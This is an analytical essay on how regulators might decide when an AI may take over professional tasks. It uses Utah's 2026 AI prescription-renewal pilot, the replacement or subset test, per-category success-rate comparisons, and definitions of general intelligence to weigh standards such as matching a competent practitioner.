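# The Competent-Practitioner Standard for Trusting AI with Professional Work

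## What is decided when an AI takes over professional work

A professional role, such as doctor, lawyer or driver, is a set of tasks, with duties attached, that a person normally needs training or a licence to perform. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now perform some of these tasks, and regulators, employers and courts have to decide how good a system must be before it is allowed to do them. One proposed answer is the competent-practitioner standard, under which an AI may take on a professional role only if it succeeds at every relevant task that an average competent practitioner can do. A competent practitioner is one who meets the field's accepted minimum standard, and an average one is typical of those who do. Some critics find the competent-practitioner standard too strict, and others too lax.

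In January 2026, officials in the US state of Utah let a company called Doctronic renew prescriptions with an AI chatbot, under a programme that allows the state to waive some laws while it tests a new technology. A patient confirms that she lives in Utah, picks a medicine from a list of about 190, answers some questions and pays $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* limits the system to renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days for medicines that a licensed provider has already prescribed. The AI may not change a treatment plan or handle controlled drugs.

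Eleven of the fourteen members of the state's medical licensing board objected to the agreement, which they had learned of only after the system went live. In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend it. The members argued that each refill, though it may look innocuous, calls for a fresh judgment about dose, side effects, new drug interactions and whether the medicine still works. The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a licensed physician was still reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. They were defending an AI whose approvals a doctor checks, while the board feared one that approves refills by itself.

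### Assisting, acting under review and acting alone

An AI assists when a professional makes the decision and the system supplies material for it, such as a summary of a patient's history or a list of possible diagnoses. An AI acts under review when the system makes the decision and a professional checks it and can correct or stop it. An AI acts alone when its decisions take effect without anyone reviewing the individual case.

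Legislative drafters have begun to make similar distinctions. The *Clinical AI Services Act*, a model bill that the US group ALEC wrote for states to adopt, separates informational AI, which suggests no specific clinical action, from advisory AI, which offers options for a provider or patient to weigh, and from supervised autonomous AI. *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (Hodges, 2026) cites a definition from the medical journal JAMA, under which systems that act alone determine care "without per-case clinician review".

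Utah's agreement moves from review towards autonomy in phases. For the first 250 requests in each group of medicines, one of Doctronic's physicians must approve the renewal before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 1,000, the pharmacy receives the renewal first and a doctor reviews it soon after. From then on, doctors review only a random sample and the cases that the system escalates under its own rules. State officials describe this last phase as semi-autonomous, with continued clinical oversight. That oversight may lead the state to change or end the programme, but if a patient's renewal is neither sampled nor escalated, no doctor will catch an error in it, and by the JAMA definition the AI is acting alone. The earlier move to reviewing renewals afterwards also matters, because the patient may already have taken a dose by the time a doctor finds an error and telephones.

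The word "oversight" obscures how the work is divided between the AI and the professional. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle said that doctors were in the loop during the pilot's first phase "but the AI is still doing all the work". In that arrangement, the doctor's remaining job is to find the AI's mistakes.

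Each arrangement needs its own evidence. For an AI that assists, the evidence must show whether the professional decides better with the system than without it. For an AI under review, a regulator needs to know how many of the system's errors the reviewers catch. When an AI acts alone, its errors go straight to the client, so their kind and severity matter as much as their number.

Utah's figures come mostly from the review phase and are weaker evidence about autonomy than they seem. Nonalgorithmic reports that patients made 2,317 requests between January and September 2026, and that the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. Doctronic puts the AI's agreement with doctors at 97 per cent and says there were no adverse events. However, both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI on 13 renewals with safety concerns. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists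 in internal medicine, warned the licensing board that agreement rates alone do not show that a tool is safe for independent use. An agreement rate gives a minor dispute over the length of a refill the same weight as a missed drug interaction. Doctronic graded its early disagreements on a published risk scale, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported none above "minor-to-moderate" in roughly the first three months. But a doctor and the AI can also agree because both lack the same information. Some drugs on the list, such as the thyroid hormone levothyroxine, need blood tests for safe use, and researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine found nothing in the public materials to show that the system has access to a patient's laboratory results.

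*From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) frames the regulator's problem as a question to ask at every stage: "What evidence is sufficient for the next level of action?"

The question is pressing in Utah. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported in July that Doctronic expected to move soon to fully automated refills. By October the state also had pilots with the companies Legion, Nolla and August AI, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

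### How people enter a profession

Professions have always had to decide when a newcomer may work unsupervised. A medical student sits examinations, then treats patients under supervision, and only later practises independently under a licence. But supervision does not always lead to independence. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), a study of a diagnostic chatbot working under doctors, distinguishes the supervision of trainees, which builds skill and is meant to end, from oversight that only protects the quality of care. Nurse practitioners, for instance, have full, reduced or restricted practice depending on the US state. Utah's agreement follows the trainee's pattern by treating review as a trial period.

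A licence also limits what its holder may do and lets a board discipline them. When a doctor renews the wrong medicine, a patient can turn to a named clinician, a licensing board and an insurer. Utah loosened part of this accountability for its pilot by agreeing not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to its contract, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

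In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) propose adapting the steps by which doctors are licensed for AI. As Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, describes the proposal in *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, an AI system would start with board examinations and a supervised pilot in accredited centres, in place of a doctor's residency. A licence would then specify the functions the system may perform, the patients it may serve and its degree of autonomy. Developers would run updated tests every year, and a board could demand changes or revoke the licence. Bressman told Perrone that Utah had in effect already begun "giving something that is not human a medical license".

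Once practitioners are admitted to a profession, the law holds all their work to a minimum standard. Under the English Bolam test (1957), a doctor is not negligent if she followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. She must match the ordinary skilled doctor in her field, not the most skilled one. Bolitho (1997) added that the accepted practice must have a logical basis, so following a profession's custom is not always a defence.

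A court applying this test looks at the act that caused the harm, so a surgeon cannot defend against one patient's claim by pointing to good results with other patients. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues on this basis that a doctor is not negligent merely for declining to follow a system that outperforms the average physician. This argument concerns human liability and does not show that a regulator should also judge an AI case by case, because a regulator deciding whether to allow a system is influencing how much harm will occur in total, while a court is assigning blame for a harm that has already happened.

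### Why an examination shows less about an AI

A professional examination tests a small sample of what the job requires. In *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, a chapter for the OECD, Hernández-Orallo gives the example of the driving test, which covers eyesight, reaction time, road signs and a practical drive. No examiner checks whether the candidate knows that a child may follow a ball into the road. Hernández-Orallo also notes that employers assessing a lorry driver take for granted that the driver can understand an order from the boss.

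A professional examination covers only some of the skills a job needs. Passing it is still good evidence of the other skills if nearly everyone who has the tested ones also has the rest. Long experience with human practitioners supports that inference for people, but not for machines. Hernández-Orallo points out that abilities that go together in humans may rest on quite different mechanisms, so a machine may have one without the other. The examination therefore lacks measurement invariance across people and machines, which would require a given score to mean the same thing in both populations.

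Developers can tune a system towards a known test, which weakens the inference further. Systems have often beaten people on a benchmark and then failed on material outside it. In *AI is failing ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*, Riemer and Peter (2026) argue that we can predict from a good bar examination score that a person will be a competent lawyer, but we cannot tell from a language model's score whether it can counsel a nervous client. They conclude that for an AI the test measures only performance on the test.

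That conclusion goes too far, because success on unfamiliar questions is some evidence about other questions of the same sort. Hernández-Orallo's examples also date from 2021 or earlier, when separate systems usually solved separate problems. One general-purpose model now drafts contracts, writes software and discusses symptoms, so a good result in one area is probably stronger evidence about the others than it used to be, though we still can't tell from a score where the model's gaps are.

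Supervised practice tests some of what an examination leaves out, but it also covers only a sample of cases. If a dangerous kind of case turns up once in 5,000 requests, there is about a 78 per cent chance that it never appears among the 1,250 requests that Utah's doctors review in a group of medicines. A trainee doctor may not meet such a case during training either, but her supervisors can assume that someone who handles common cases sensibly will notice when a rare one looks wrong. It is uncertain whether the same assumption holds for an AI.

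### Which human, and which failures

"As good as a doctor" can mean several different standards, depending on which doctor is meant. The minimally competent practitioner only just qualifies for a licence. The average practitioner is a higher standard, which many people already in practice don't meet. An expert is a higher standard still. The best available person is whoever the client could otherwise reach, which may be a specialist in a city hospital at noon, or nobody in a remote town at night.

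Hernández-Orallo calls the human average a misleading threshold and would rather see where a score falls in the whole range of human results. The choice of cases can also mislead. Berz cites a Microsoft system that reached up to 85 per cent accuracy on case studies where experienced physicians scored less than a quarter of that. These cases were hard even for experienced doctors, so doing well on them doesn't show how the system would do on the simple cases that a minimally competent doctor gets right.

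People also fall short of their own ideals. Utah's licensing board described what a refill ought to involve. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to require access to patients' existing health records. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) weighed the benefits against the information that prescribers across the country routinely have when they renew a medicine. An AI system could fail to meet the board's description and still match ordinary practice.

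None of these yardsticks measures how failures are distributed. A blind spot is a recognisable group of cases within a role, such as emergencies or implausible test results, in which the AI regularly fails and the average competent practitioner does not. A single error is not a blind spot, and neither is a disease that doctors and the AI both miss, however much harm it does. Hernández-Orallo describes the opposite extreme, in which an AI fails only on examples that people also fail on and may really be better than they are.

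In a 2023 online forum discussion, a commenter described asking ChatGPT about a blood test that showed potassium at 20 mmol/L and calcium too low to detect. Healthy potassium is roughly 3.5 to 5, and a true level of 20 would be fatal. The chatbot discussed high potassium and low calcium as if the patient had both. A doctor would suspect a spoiled sample, and a very good one might guess that the tube contained the anticoagulant EDTA, which binds calcium and commonly comes as a potassium salt. One user's report is weak evidence even about that model, which is now old. But the example shows how a system could answer textbook questions about potassium correctly and still fail to check whether a test result is possible.

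People disagree about how much such a gap should count, and about whether any test result could make human review unnecessary. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, insisted that physicians "have to be in the loop", while the former White House health adviser Zeke Emanuel and his co-authors had just argued in JAMA that keeping them there may lead to worse outcomes. The main positions number four:

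- The competent-practitioner view requires an AI to succeed wherever an average competent practitioner would, so that one blind spot within its permitted tasks is enough to keep it out.
- The overall-results view admits an AI once its total results, weighted by how often each kind of case occurs and how much harm a failure does, are at least as good as the practitioner's.
- The margin view asks for more than equality: the AI must be better than the practitioner by a stated amount.
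- The responsible-professional view holds that no score is sufficient, because a person must remain answerable for the work and able to correct or stop it.

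## The view that an AI must succeed wherever a competent practitioner would

The competent-practitioner view relies on the subset test, which requires the AI to succeed in every case that a competent practitioner would handle successfully. The AI may also succeed in other cases, and it may fail where the practitioner would fail too, but better results on coughs and colds can't make up for missing an emergency that the practitioner would have caught.

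### The replacement test

Joseph Sifakis (2023), in *Testing System Intelligence*, gives a formal version of the same idea, which he calls the replacement test. Sifakis, a computer scientist, meant it as a definition of intelligence broader than the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. He did not propose it as a licensing rule, though it translates easily into one. A system S1 can replace a system S2 in a task if:

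for every t in Dom(x): P(t, C[S2](t)) ⇒ P(t, C[S1](t))

In the professional case, S1 is the AI and S2 is the practitioner. The variable x is the input to the task, Dom(x) is the set of all inputs that could arise, and t is one of them, such as a single patient's request. C is the context in which both systems work, so C[S2](t) is what the practitioner does with case t in that context. P is the success criterion, which is true when the response to t is successful. The arrow means "implies", so the formula means that whenever the practitioner succeeds at a case, the AI does too.

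The test requires the AI to succeed wherever a competent practitioner would. This is logically equivalent to requiring that the AI fail only where the practitioner would also fail.

One set is a proper subset of another if the second contains everything in the first and at least one thing more. If the practitioner's successes are a proper subset of the AI's, the AI can do everything she can and something else. If the two sets are identical, Sifakis calls the systems equivalent, and the AI still passes. If the AI's successes are a proper subset of the practitioner's, the AI is weaker, because it fails at something she can do and can do nothing she can't. The direction is easy to confuse because it reverses for failures, where the AI's must be a subset of the practitioner's.

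The choice of context and success criterion can change the result. For self-driving cars, Sifakis includes road types, speeds, weather and traffic rules in the context. In medicine, a comparison carried out by text message deprives the doctor of what she would notice when the patient walked in, so an AI that passes by text has not shown that it could replace her in a clinic. The criterion can include speed, which matters in an emergency, as well as correctness. A computer can check whether a simulated car obeyed a traffic rule, but Sifakis doubts that anyone can write a rigorous criterion for open-ended conversation, so human judges have to decide what counts as a good answer.

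The criterion also treats all failures alike. Suppose a doctor chooses a second-best antibiotic, and the AI chooses one to which the patient is allergic. Because the doctor also failed, the criterion doesn't count the AI's failure against it, even though the AI's mistake is far more dangerous. To address this, a regulator could run the test twice, once for correct treatment and once for avoiding serious harm.

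### Why one blind spot might be enough to refuse permission

An AI that passes the subset test serves every client well whom the practitioner would have served well. The regulator doesn't have to decide how many quicker refills are worth one missed heart attack, or find out how often heart attacks come up. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) defines the same relation between two language models and calls it dominance. A model that dominates another does at least as well on any fixed mix of questions. An AI that passed would therefore remain at least as good as the practitioner even if an epidemic changed which patients came in.

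This guarantee can fail when people choose what to ask based on what they think the system can do. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not simpler single-variable calculus. The second model is strictly more capable, but a user who sees it solve hard calculus problems may trust it with easy ones and end up with more wrong answers than a user who asks the first model only to do arithmetic. Similarly, patients might bring an AI problems they would never have brought to the practitioner it replaced. The subset test therefore protects clients only within a defined scope of permitted tasks and conditions.

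The calculus example also shows how clients rely on professionals. A patient who has seen a doctor diagnose a rare disease assumes that the doctor can read a thermometer. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) calls this expectation monotonicity: an agent that succeeds in a difficult situation should also succeed in a comparable easier one. Engineers rely on it when they test a system under the worst conditions and infer that it will cope with milder ones. According to Sifakis, simulations show that AI driving agents do not reliably meet this expectation, and a car that gets through a crowded scene may fail when testers remove some of the obstacles.

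Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that people expect monotonicity from an AI even when it is absent. They gave ChatGPT 3.5, a model now several generations old, 414 school mathematics problems. It got 82 per cent right, against 67 per cent for the average person, but its success was uncorrelated with how hard people found a problem. Participants still predicted that it would do better on the problems that people find easy. In a later experiment, participants learned by trial and error when to use a person and when to use the AI. People were better at the easy problems, by 78 per cent to 66, and the AI was better at the hard ones. Even after 60 rounds, 34 per cent of those who saw a human-like AI chose it for both kinds of problem, compared with 15 per cent of those who saw it presented as a plain "black box". Each group had fewer than 60 people. The participants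 who chose the AI for both gave it work that a person would have done better, which is the mistake that the subset test guards against.

Colleagues and procedures also rely on errors following human patterns. Surgical teams count their instruments and mark the correct limb because people are known to leave instruments inside patients and operate on the wrong limb. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, point out that human errors tend to cluster at the edge of a person's knowledge, get worse with fatigue and often come with an admission of ignorance. They argue that language models' errors lack these warning signs, so safeguards designed for people will miss some of them. If an AI failed only where practitioners fail, existing checks would at least target the kinds of errors it makes.

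*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested a version of this argument. Online workers sorted objects with advice from an AI. A worker earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice, lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice, and earned nothing for working out the answer herself. Over 75 rounds, the workers learned where the AI tended to fail. The researchers then replaced it with a version that was right 85 per cent of the time instead of 80. Teams given the new version did better than teams that kept the old one if the update only removed old errors, but worse if it introduced new kinds of error, because workers went on trusting the AI where it now failed. This loss might shrink as workers relearned the AI's weaknesses, but in medicine, patients would be the ones harmed by mistakes made in the meantime.

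There is some evidence that people do not need an AI to fail the way humans do. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool that drew diagrams and made mistakes on either the simplest or the most complex ones. Participants then bid to use the tool. Those who had seen it fail on the simplest diagrams bid an average of 23 cents and the others 25 cents, a difference that was not statistically significant. Anthis and colleagues compare such tools to calculators, which are nothing like people, but we rely on them without hesitation because we know what they can do.

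This is a good reply to the view that an AI must resemble a person to be trusted, but a weaker reply to the argument about protection. The participants watched the errors happen and then saw a summary of them, whereas a patient sees one answer and usually can't tell whether it is wrong. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes the weaknesses of generative AI as local and opaque: good and bad answers lie close together, and users do not know at first where the bad ones are. A hidden weakness harms people who could have taken their cases elsewhere if they had known about it, as people do with the things a calculator can't do.

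### No practitioner passes the strict test

The main objection to the subset test is that people fail it too. A doctor who spots a drug interaction on Monday may miss the same one on Friday when she is tired, but the formula assumes that a practitioner either always succeeds on a given case or always fails. Two competent doctors also fail on different cases, perhaps because one has seen more skin disease and the other more heart disease.

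Almost no practitioner could replace another if she had to succeed in every case where the other would. Suppose two practitioners each succeed in 90 per cent of cases and their errors are independent. In any one case, the chance that the first succeeds and the second fails is 9 per cent. The chance that this never happens in 50 cases is less than 1 per cent. If both succeed 99 per cent of the time, the chance that it never happens in 1,000 cases is about 1 in 20,000. A practitioner compared with herself a month later would do no better, unless she repeated her own mistakes.

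AI systems fail this standard even when they are compared with their own earlier versions. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive releases of small language models that anyone can download. Each newer model was more accurate on average, yet it got some questions wrong that its predecessor had answered correctly. In five pairs of models tested on one set of programming problems, the older model solved between 121 and 296 problems, and the newer one failed 17 to 40 of those. Random variation does not explain this, because the researchers set the models to choose the most probable word at each step. An earlier study, *MUSCLE* (2024), found that such reversals reached more than 60 per cent in some cases and were more common when the new model was only slightly better. These are not the most capable systems,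 for which the rates may be lower. But requiring each new model to succeed wherever its predecessor did would have blocked most of these upgrades, so the rule is too strict to be a general test of improvement.

Although a single counterexample is enough to show that an AI fails this standard, no finite number of successes can prove that it would succeed in every case where the practitioner would. Sifakis accepts this limit in both papers, and the earlier one concludes that comparing systems over an unlimited range of inputs requires statistical methods.

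Bansal and colleagues had run into the same difficulty with their own rule for updates, which has the same logical form as the replacement test. They call full compliance a "nice ideal" that is difficult to satisfy in practice, and instead score an update by the share of cases the old system got right that the new one also gets right. When they used more data to retrain a simple model that predicts deaths in hospital, its overall accuracy improved, but its score was only 40 per cent. The score is easy to measure, but it is an average, so it can be high even if the new system consistently fails on one type of case.

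### Comparing success rates for each kind of case

A better repair keeps the requirement that the AI must not fall short anywhere, but applies it to kinds of case instead of individual cases. The AI passes if:

for every kind of case k: AI's success rate on k ≥ practitioner's success rate on k − ε

The letter ε (epsilon) stands for a small tolerance, such as two percentage points. A doctor's bad Friday now slightly lowers her success rate but no longer changes what counts as a success for her.

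Suppose that a clinic sees 1,000 cases, of which 900 are routine, 90 are unusual and 10 are emergencies. The figures are invented.

| Kind of case | Cases | Practitioner succeeds | AI succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 900 | 810 (90%) | 873 (97%) |
| Unusual | 90 | 72 (80%) | 81 (90%) |
| Emergency | 10 | 9 (90%) | 4 (40%) |
| All cases | 1,000 | 891 | 958 |

The AI gets 67 more cases right, and it is better on 99 per cent of the clinic's work. It still fails the repaired test, because it correctly handles only 40 per cent of emergencies and the practitioner handles 90 per cent, a gap too large for any small tolerance to allow. Whether the extra successes are worth five more mishandled emergencies depends on how much harm each failure does, but on the competent-practitioner view the regulator does not accept worse emergency care in exchange for more successes elsewhere.

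In the same example, a single score can hide the AI's failures in emergencies. The AI must mishandle at least five of the nine emergencies that the practitioner handled correctly. If all its other failures fell on cases that she also got wrong, it would keep 886 of her 891 successes. Bansal and colleagues' measure would then be 99.4 per cent, even though the system mishandles most emergencies.

The repair weakens the original guarantee. The practitioner might have correctly treated some of the 27 routine patients whom the AI fails, so individuals can still end up worse off. But nobody could have identified them beforehand, and every routine patient had a better chance with the AI. An emergency patient has a much worse chance with the AI, for a reason that someone could have known in advance.

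#### How finely to divide the cases

The result depends on how cases are divided into kinds. If the clinic grouped the unusual cases and the emergencies together as "non-routine", the practitioner would succeed at 81 of the 100 and the AI at 85. The AI would then pass despite its blind spot. A developer seeking approval would have a reason to prefer broad categories.

Dividing the cases so finely that each is its own kind turns the repaired test back into the strict one, which no human passes. An opponent of the AI could also wait for the results and then define a kind containing exactly the cases the AI got wrong. To prevent both manipulations, the regulator should fix the kinds before testing and define them by features that someone could recognise before knowing the outcome, such as chest pain or an impossible blood result. Narrower kinds also contain fewer cases, so their success rates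 are harder to measure.

According to Sifakis, software engineers treat two test cases as equivalent if the success criterion gives the same verdict on both, and then test only one case from each group. This can fail with neural networks, which can misclassify an image after a change too slight for a human judge to notice. A category that looks uniform to doctors may therefore include some cases where the AI fails, and regulators will sometimes have to split a category after deployment because of failures that nobody foresaw.

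#### How much tolerance to allow

A fixed tolerance is more generous than it looks when failures are rare. If practitioners succeed 90 per cent of the time, a tolerance of one point lets the failure rate rise from 10 to 11 per cent. If they succeed 99.9 per cent of the time, the same tolerance lets it rise from 0.1 to 1.1 per cent, which is eleven times as many failures. For the most reliable parts of professional work, it would make more sense to limit the proportional increase in the failure rate.

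If the tolerance is too small, though, the objection about human practitioners still applies, because many competent people are below average at something. A practitioner with a 90 per cent chance of coming within the tolerance on each of 20 kinds of case has only about a 12 per cent chance of doing so on all of them, if her results are independent. It therefore seems reasonable to base the tolerance for each kind of case on how much competent practitioners differ. An AI that is slightly worse than average with rashes, as many doctors are, would then pass, but one that misses most emergencies would not.

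An AI that fails on one kind of case could still handle the others. If the clinic in the example gave the ten emergencies to the practitioner and everything else to the AI, it would get 963 cases right, more than either would alone. But someone has to recognise the emergencies before the AI deals with them, and the AI may be failing at emergencies because it doesn't recognise them.

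## Whether to compare all ordinary human abilities or only those the field needs

A receptionist with no medical training may hear a caller gasping between words, recognise an emergency and fetch a doctor without knowing what is wrong. Supporters of the subset test must decide whether it should cover ordinary abilities like hers. The general version requires an AI to succeed at everything an average person can do, while the field version covers only the profession's tasks.

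### Definitions of general intelligence

The closest worked-out versions of the general standard are definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that is about as capable as a person across most mental work. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard at the abilities of a well-educated adult. It adapts psychologists' tests of people and sorts them into ten components, each worth 10 per cent: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Many of the tasks are simple, such as saying what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete, or whether two rhythms match. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 per cent and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing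 long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues give no scores for later models on their website.

"Levels of AGI", a Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), rates AI systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. A "competent" AGI does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks. The comparison includes only people who have the relevant skill, so an AI's English writing is compared with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. The paper doesn't list the tasks or set the share a system must pass, though Morris and colleagues expect that share to be very high and probably below 100 per cent. The September 2025 revision renamed the level for the top 1 per cent from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional" and still listed competent AGI as not yet achieved.

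According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised "Levels of AGI" for treating systems as either narrow or general, and proposed five levels of breadth. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a DeepMind follow-up, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) replace the single rating with a profile across ten mental faculties. They compare systems with a representative sample of adults who finished upper secondary school.

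None of these groups quite represents the average person, and a pass would be harder than it sounds. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that beats the median on all ten faculties as matching at least half the sample. But if the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would beat the median on all ten. Human abilities tend to go together, so the real share is higher, but still less than half.

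There is also a problem with adding up the scores. The subset test doesn't allow strengths to make up for weaknesses, but an average does. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this, and warn that a system with a total of 90 per cent and no ability to store memories would be severely impaired. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces their average with a family of averages:

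score = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Each s is the score on one ability and n is the number of abilities. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, weak abilities lower the total more, and as p approaches minus infinity, the total approaches the weakest score. (The formula doesn't work at p = 0, so Fourati uses the geometric mean there.) In the version of the scores Fourati used, GPT-5 gets 58 per cent at p = 1 and 0 at p = −1, and its average over that range is 24. The subset test corresponds to the extreme case, where one weak ability decides the result. Fourati considers that extreme impractical because the total would change only when the weakest ability improved. That objection is fair for a measure of progress, but a regulator deciding whether to admit a system needs only a yes or a no.

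A regulator who wanted to compare all ordinary human abilities would have no agreed test to adopt. In September 2026 the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia and the president of OpenAI suggested that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived with the model GPT-6 Astra. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither had given a definition or a threshold, and that no test is generally accepted. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, rose from 62.7 per cent with the standard software to 99.9 per cent with software that kept its reasoning between requests.

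### The man with the broken leg

The best reason for testing general abilities comes from an example the American psychologist Paul Meehl gave in the 1950s. A formula uses a few facts about a man, such as his age and occupation, to predict that he will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who hears that he has just broken his leg would expect him to stay at home. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are too rare to show up in the data. Adding them would not help much, since a funeral, a power cut or a new baby would also keep him away, and nobody could list everything that might.

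Professional work depends on everyday knowledge as well as training. Suppose a man collecting insulin in July mentions that he is living in his car. The prescription is valid and the dose is right, but heat spoils insulin, and a parked car gets very hot in summer. The pharmacist learned about insulin in training and about cars from ordinary life, and she needs both to see the problem. A supporter of the general version would test all ordinary knowledge, because nobody can say in advance which piece of it a case will require.

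However, an AI that has the knowledge may not use it unprompted. The question about the glass bottle makes clear what the AI should think about, but the man with the insulin doesn't ask about heat. An AI that could explain what a hot car does to insulin might still hand it over without comment. Burnell and colleagues include a relevant ability, stimulus-driven attention, which is the capacity to have one's attention drawn by something new or changed. But they also report large gaps in the existing tests of attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking). The general tests available now are therefore weakest at measuring the abilities that matter most in Meehl's example.

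The example also makes exceptions look easier to judge than they are, because a broken leg is a plain fact with an obvious consequence. Meehl and two colleagues later warned that clinicians see too many exceptions. An AI that withheld medicine over every stray remark would be no better than one that ignored all such remarks.

### Irrelevant failures

Neither a tax adviser nor an AI that does tax work needs to recognise faces. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) compared a Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with people on two tests. The model scored about two standard deviations above the human average in a mathematics competition, which would put it in roughly the top 3 per cent of entrants, and one standard deviation below average on visual puzzles. If the standard covered all ordinary human abilities, the puzzle score alone would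 keep the model out of tax work. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored above the human average on both tests, so this obstacle would have disappeared for a reason unrelated to tax.

Licensing bodies do not require people to have every ordinary human ability. A blind solicitor or a deaf accountant can practise, although each lacks an ability that most people have. Employers do not look for all-round ability either. Todd points out in *Do we already have AGI?* that we fill most jobs with specialists, not people picked at random.

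Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, go further and argue that humans are not general at all. Evolution fitted us for the tasks that mattered to our survival, and even the best human chess player plays far worse than a computer. People are still very useful, so an AI need not be general to be useful. This argument supports dropping irrelevant abilities from the test, but it doesn't support judging an AI only by a fixed list of tasks, because they want systems that can quickly learn new ones.

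The general version is also too lax on its own. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out specialised know-how, and say that their score does not directly predict which work AI will automate. A system could score 100 per cent without knowing how to dispense drugs. Anyone applying the general version to a profession has to add that profession's own tasks.

### How professions list their tasks

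Licensing bodies usually build such a list through a job analysis. A panel of practitioners drafts the tasks and the knowledge they require, and a larger group rates how often each task comes up and how much it matters. The licensing body drops the tasks with low ratings and uses the rest to decide how much of the examination to give each area. The US licensing examination for pharmacists, for example, is based on surveys of practising pharmacists. To set the pass mark, many bodies ask a panel to estimate how likely a barely competent candidate is to answer each question correctly.

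Governments also keep general catalogues of work. Morris, Altman and colleagues count 232 work activities in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, and about 14,000 skills in ESCO, the European Commission's equivalent. They warn that a full list may be too long to use and that any shorter selection may be hard to justify.

A job analysis records pharmacists' specialized skills well but ordinary human abilities less well, because the practitioners who fill in the survey take those abilities for granted. They also don't usually think of noticing as a task. Pharmacists start dispensing when someone hands over a prescription, but no similar event prompts them to notice that a customer seems confused.

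Asking, refusing and referring a patient are easier to name. Britain's pharmacy regulator, for example, expects pharmacists to use their judgement and to speak up when they have concerns. But such a standard can't list the occasions for speaking up, and a candidate can recite the duty without recognising when it applies. "Levels of AGI" is more helpful than most task lists because it treats knowing when to ask a human for help as a prerequisite for generality.

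A list of a field's tasks may omit the abilities AI is weakest at. Mineault and Griffiths (2026) argue in *Cognitive Dark Matter* that some abilities that shape human behaviour rarely show up in the text and images used to train AI, so models learn them poorly. If pharmacists seldom write down what they notice, for example, the ability to notice it could be missing from both the task list and the training data.

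### A pharmacist under both versions

US rules for patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, are a good guide to a pharmacist's listed tasks. Before dispensing, the pharmacist checks for duplicate treatments, harmful interactions, wrong doses, allergies and signs of misuse. An AI with a complete patient record could do much of this well, and pharmacy software has flagged interactions for decades. The two versions of the test differ on the rest of the job. The middle position in the last column requires an AI to do the field's tasks and to have the general abilities those tasks depend on.

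| Part of the work | General version | Field version | Middle position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling whether two rhythms match | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Catching an antibiotic that makes a blood thinner dangerously strong | Not required | Required | Required |
| Knowing that a parked car gets hot | Required | Not required | Required |
| Raising the heat problem when nobody asks | Barely tested | Required only if someone listed it | Required |
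| Refusing a prescription that looks forged | Not required | Required, often as a rule to know | Required in realistic cases |

An AI could therefore pass the general version but be unable to dispense safely, or pass a test based on the field's list but give the man his insulin without mentioning the heat. Requiring both would keep out the first AI but might still admit the second, and it would put the rhythms back in the test.

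### Field tasks and the abilities beneath them

Morris, Altman and colleagues suggest something close to the middle position. They expect that AI could replace workers in some sectors before it reaches expert level in every skill, as long as its weakest skill is good enough and its strengths match the work. This is a forecast about jobs, not a rule for deciding what AI may do. If it were used as a rule, the minimum across all skills would still exclude an AI tax adviser that did badly on tasks involving faces.

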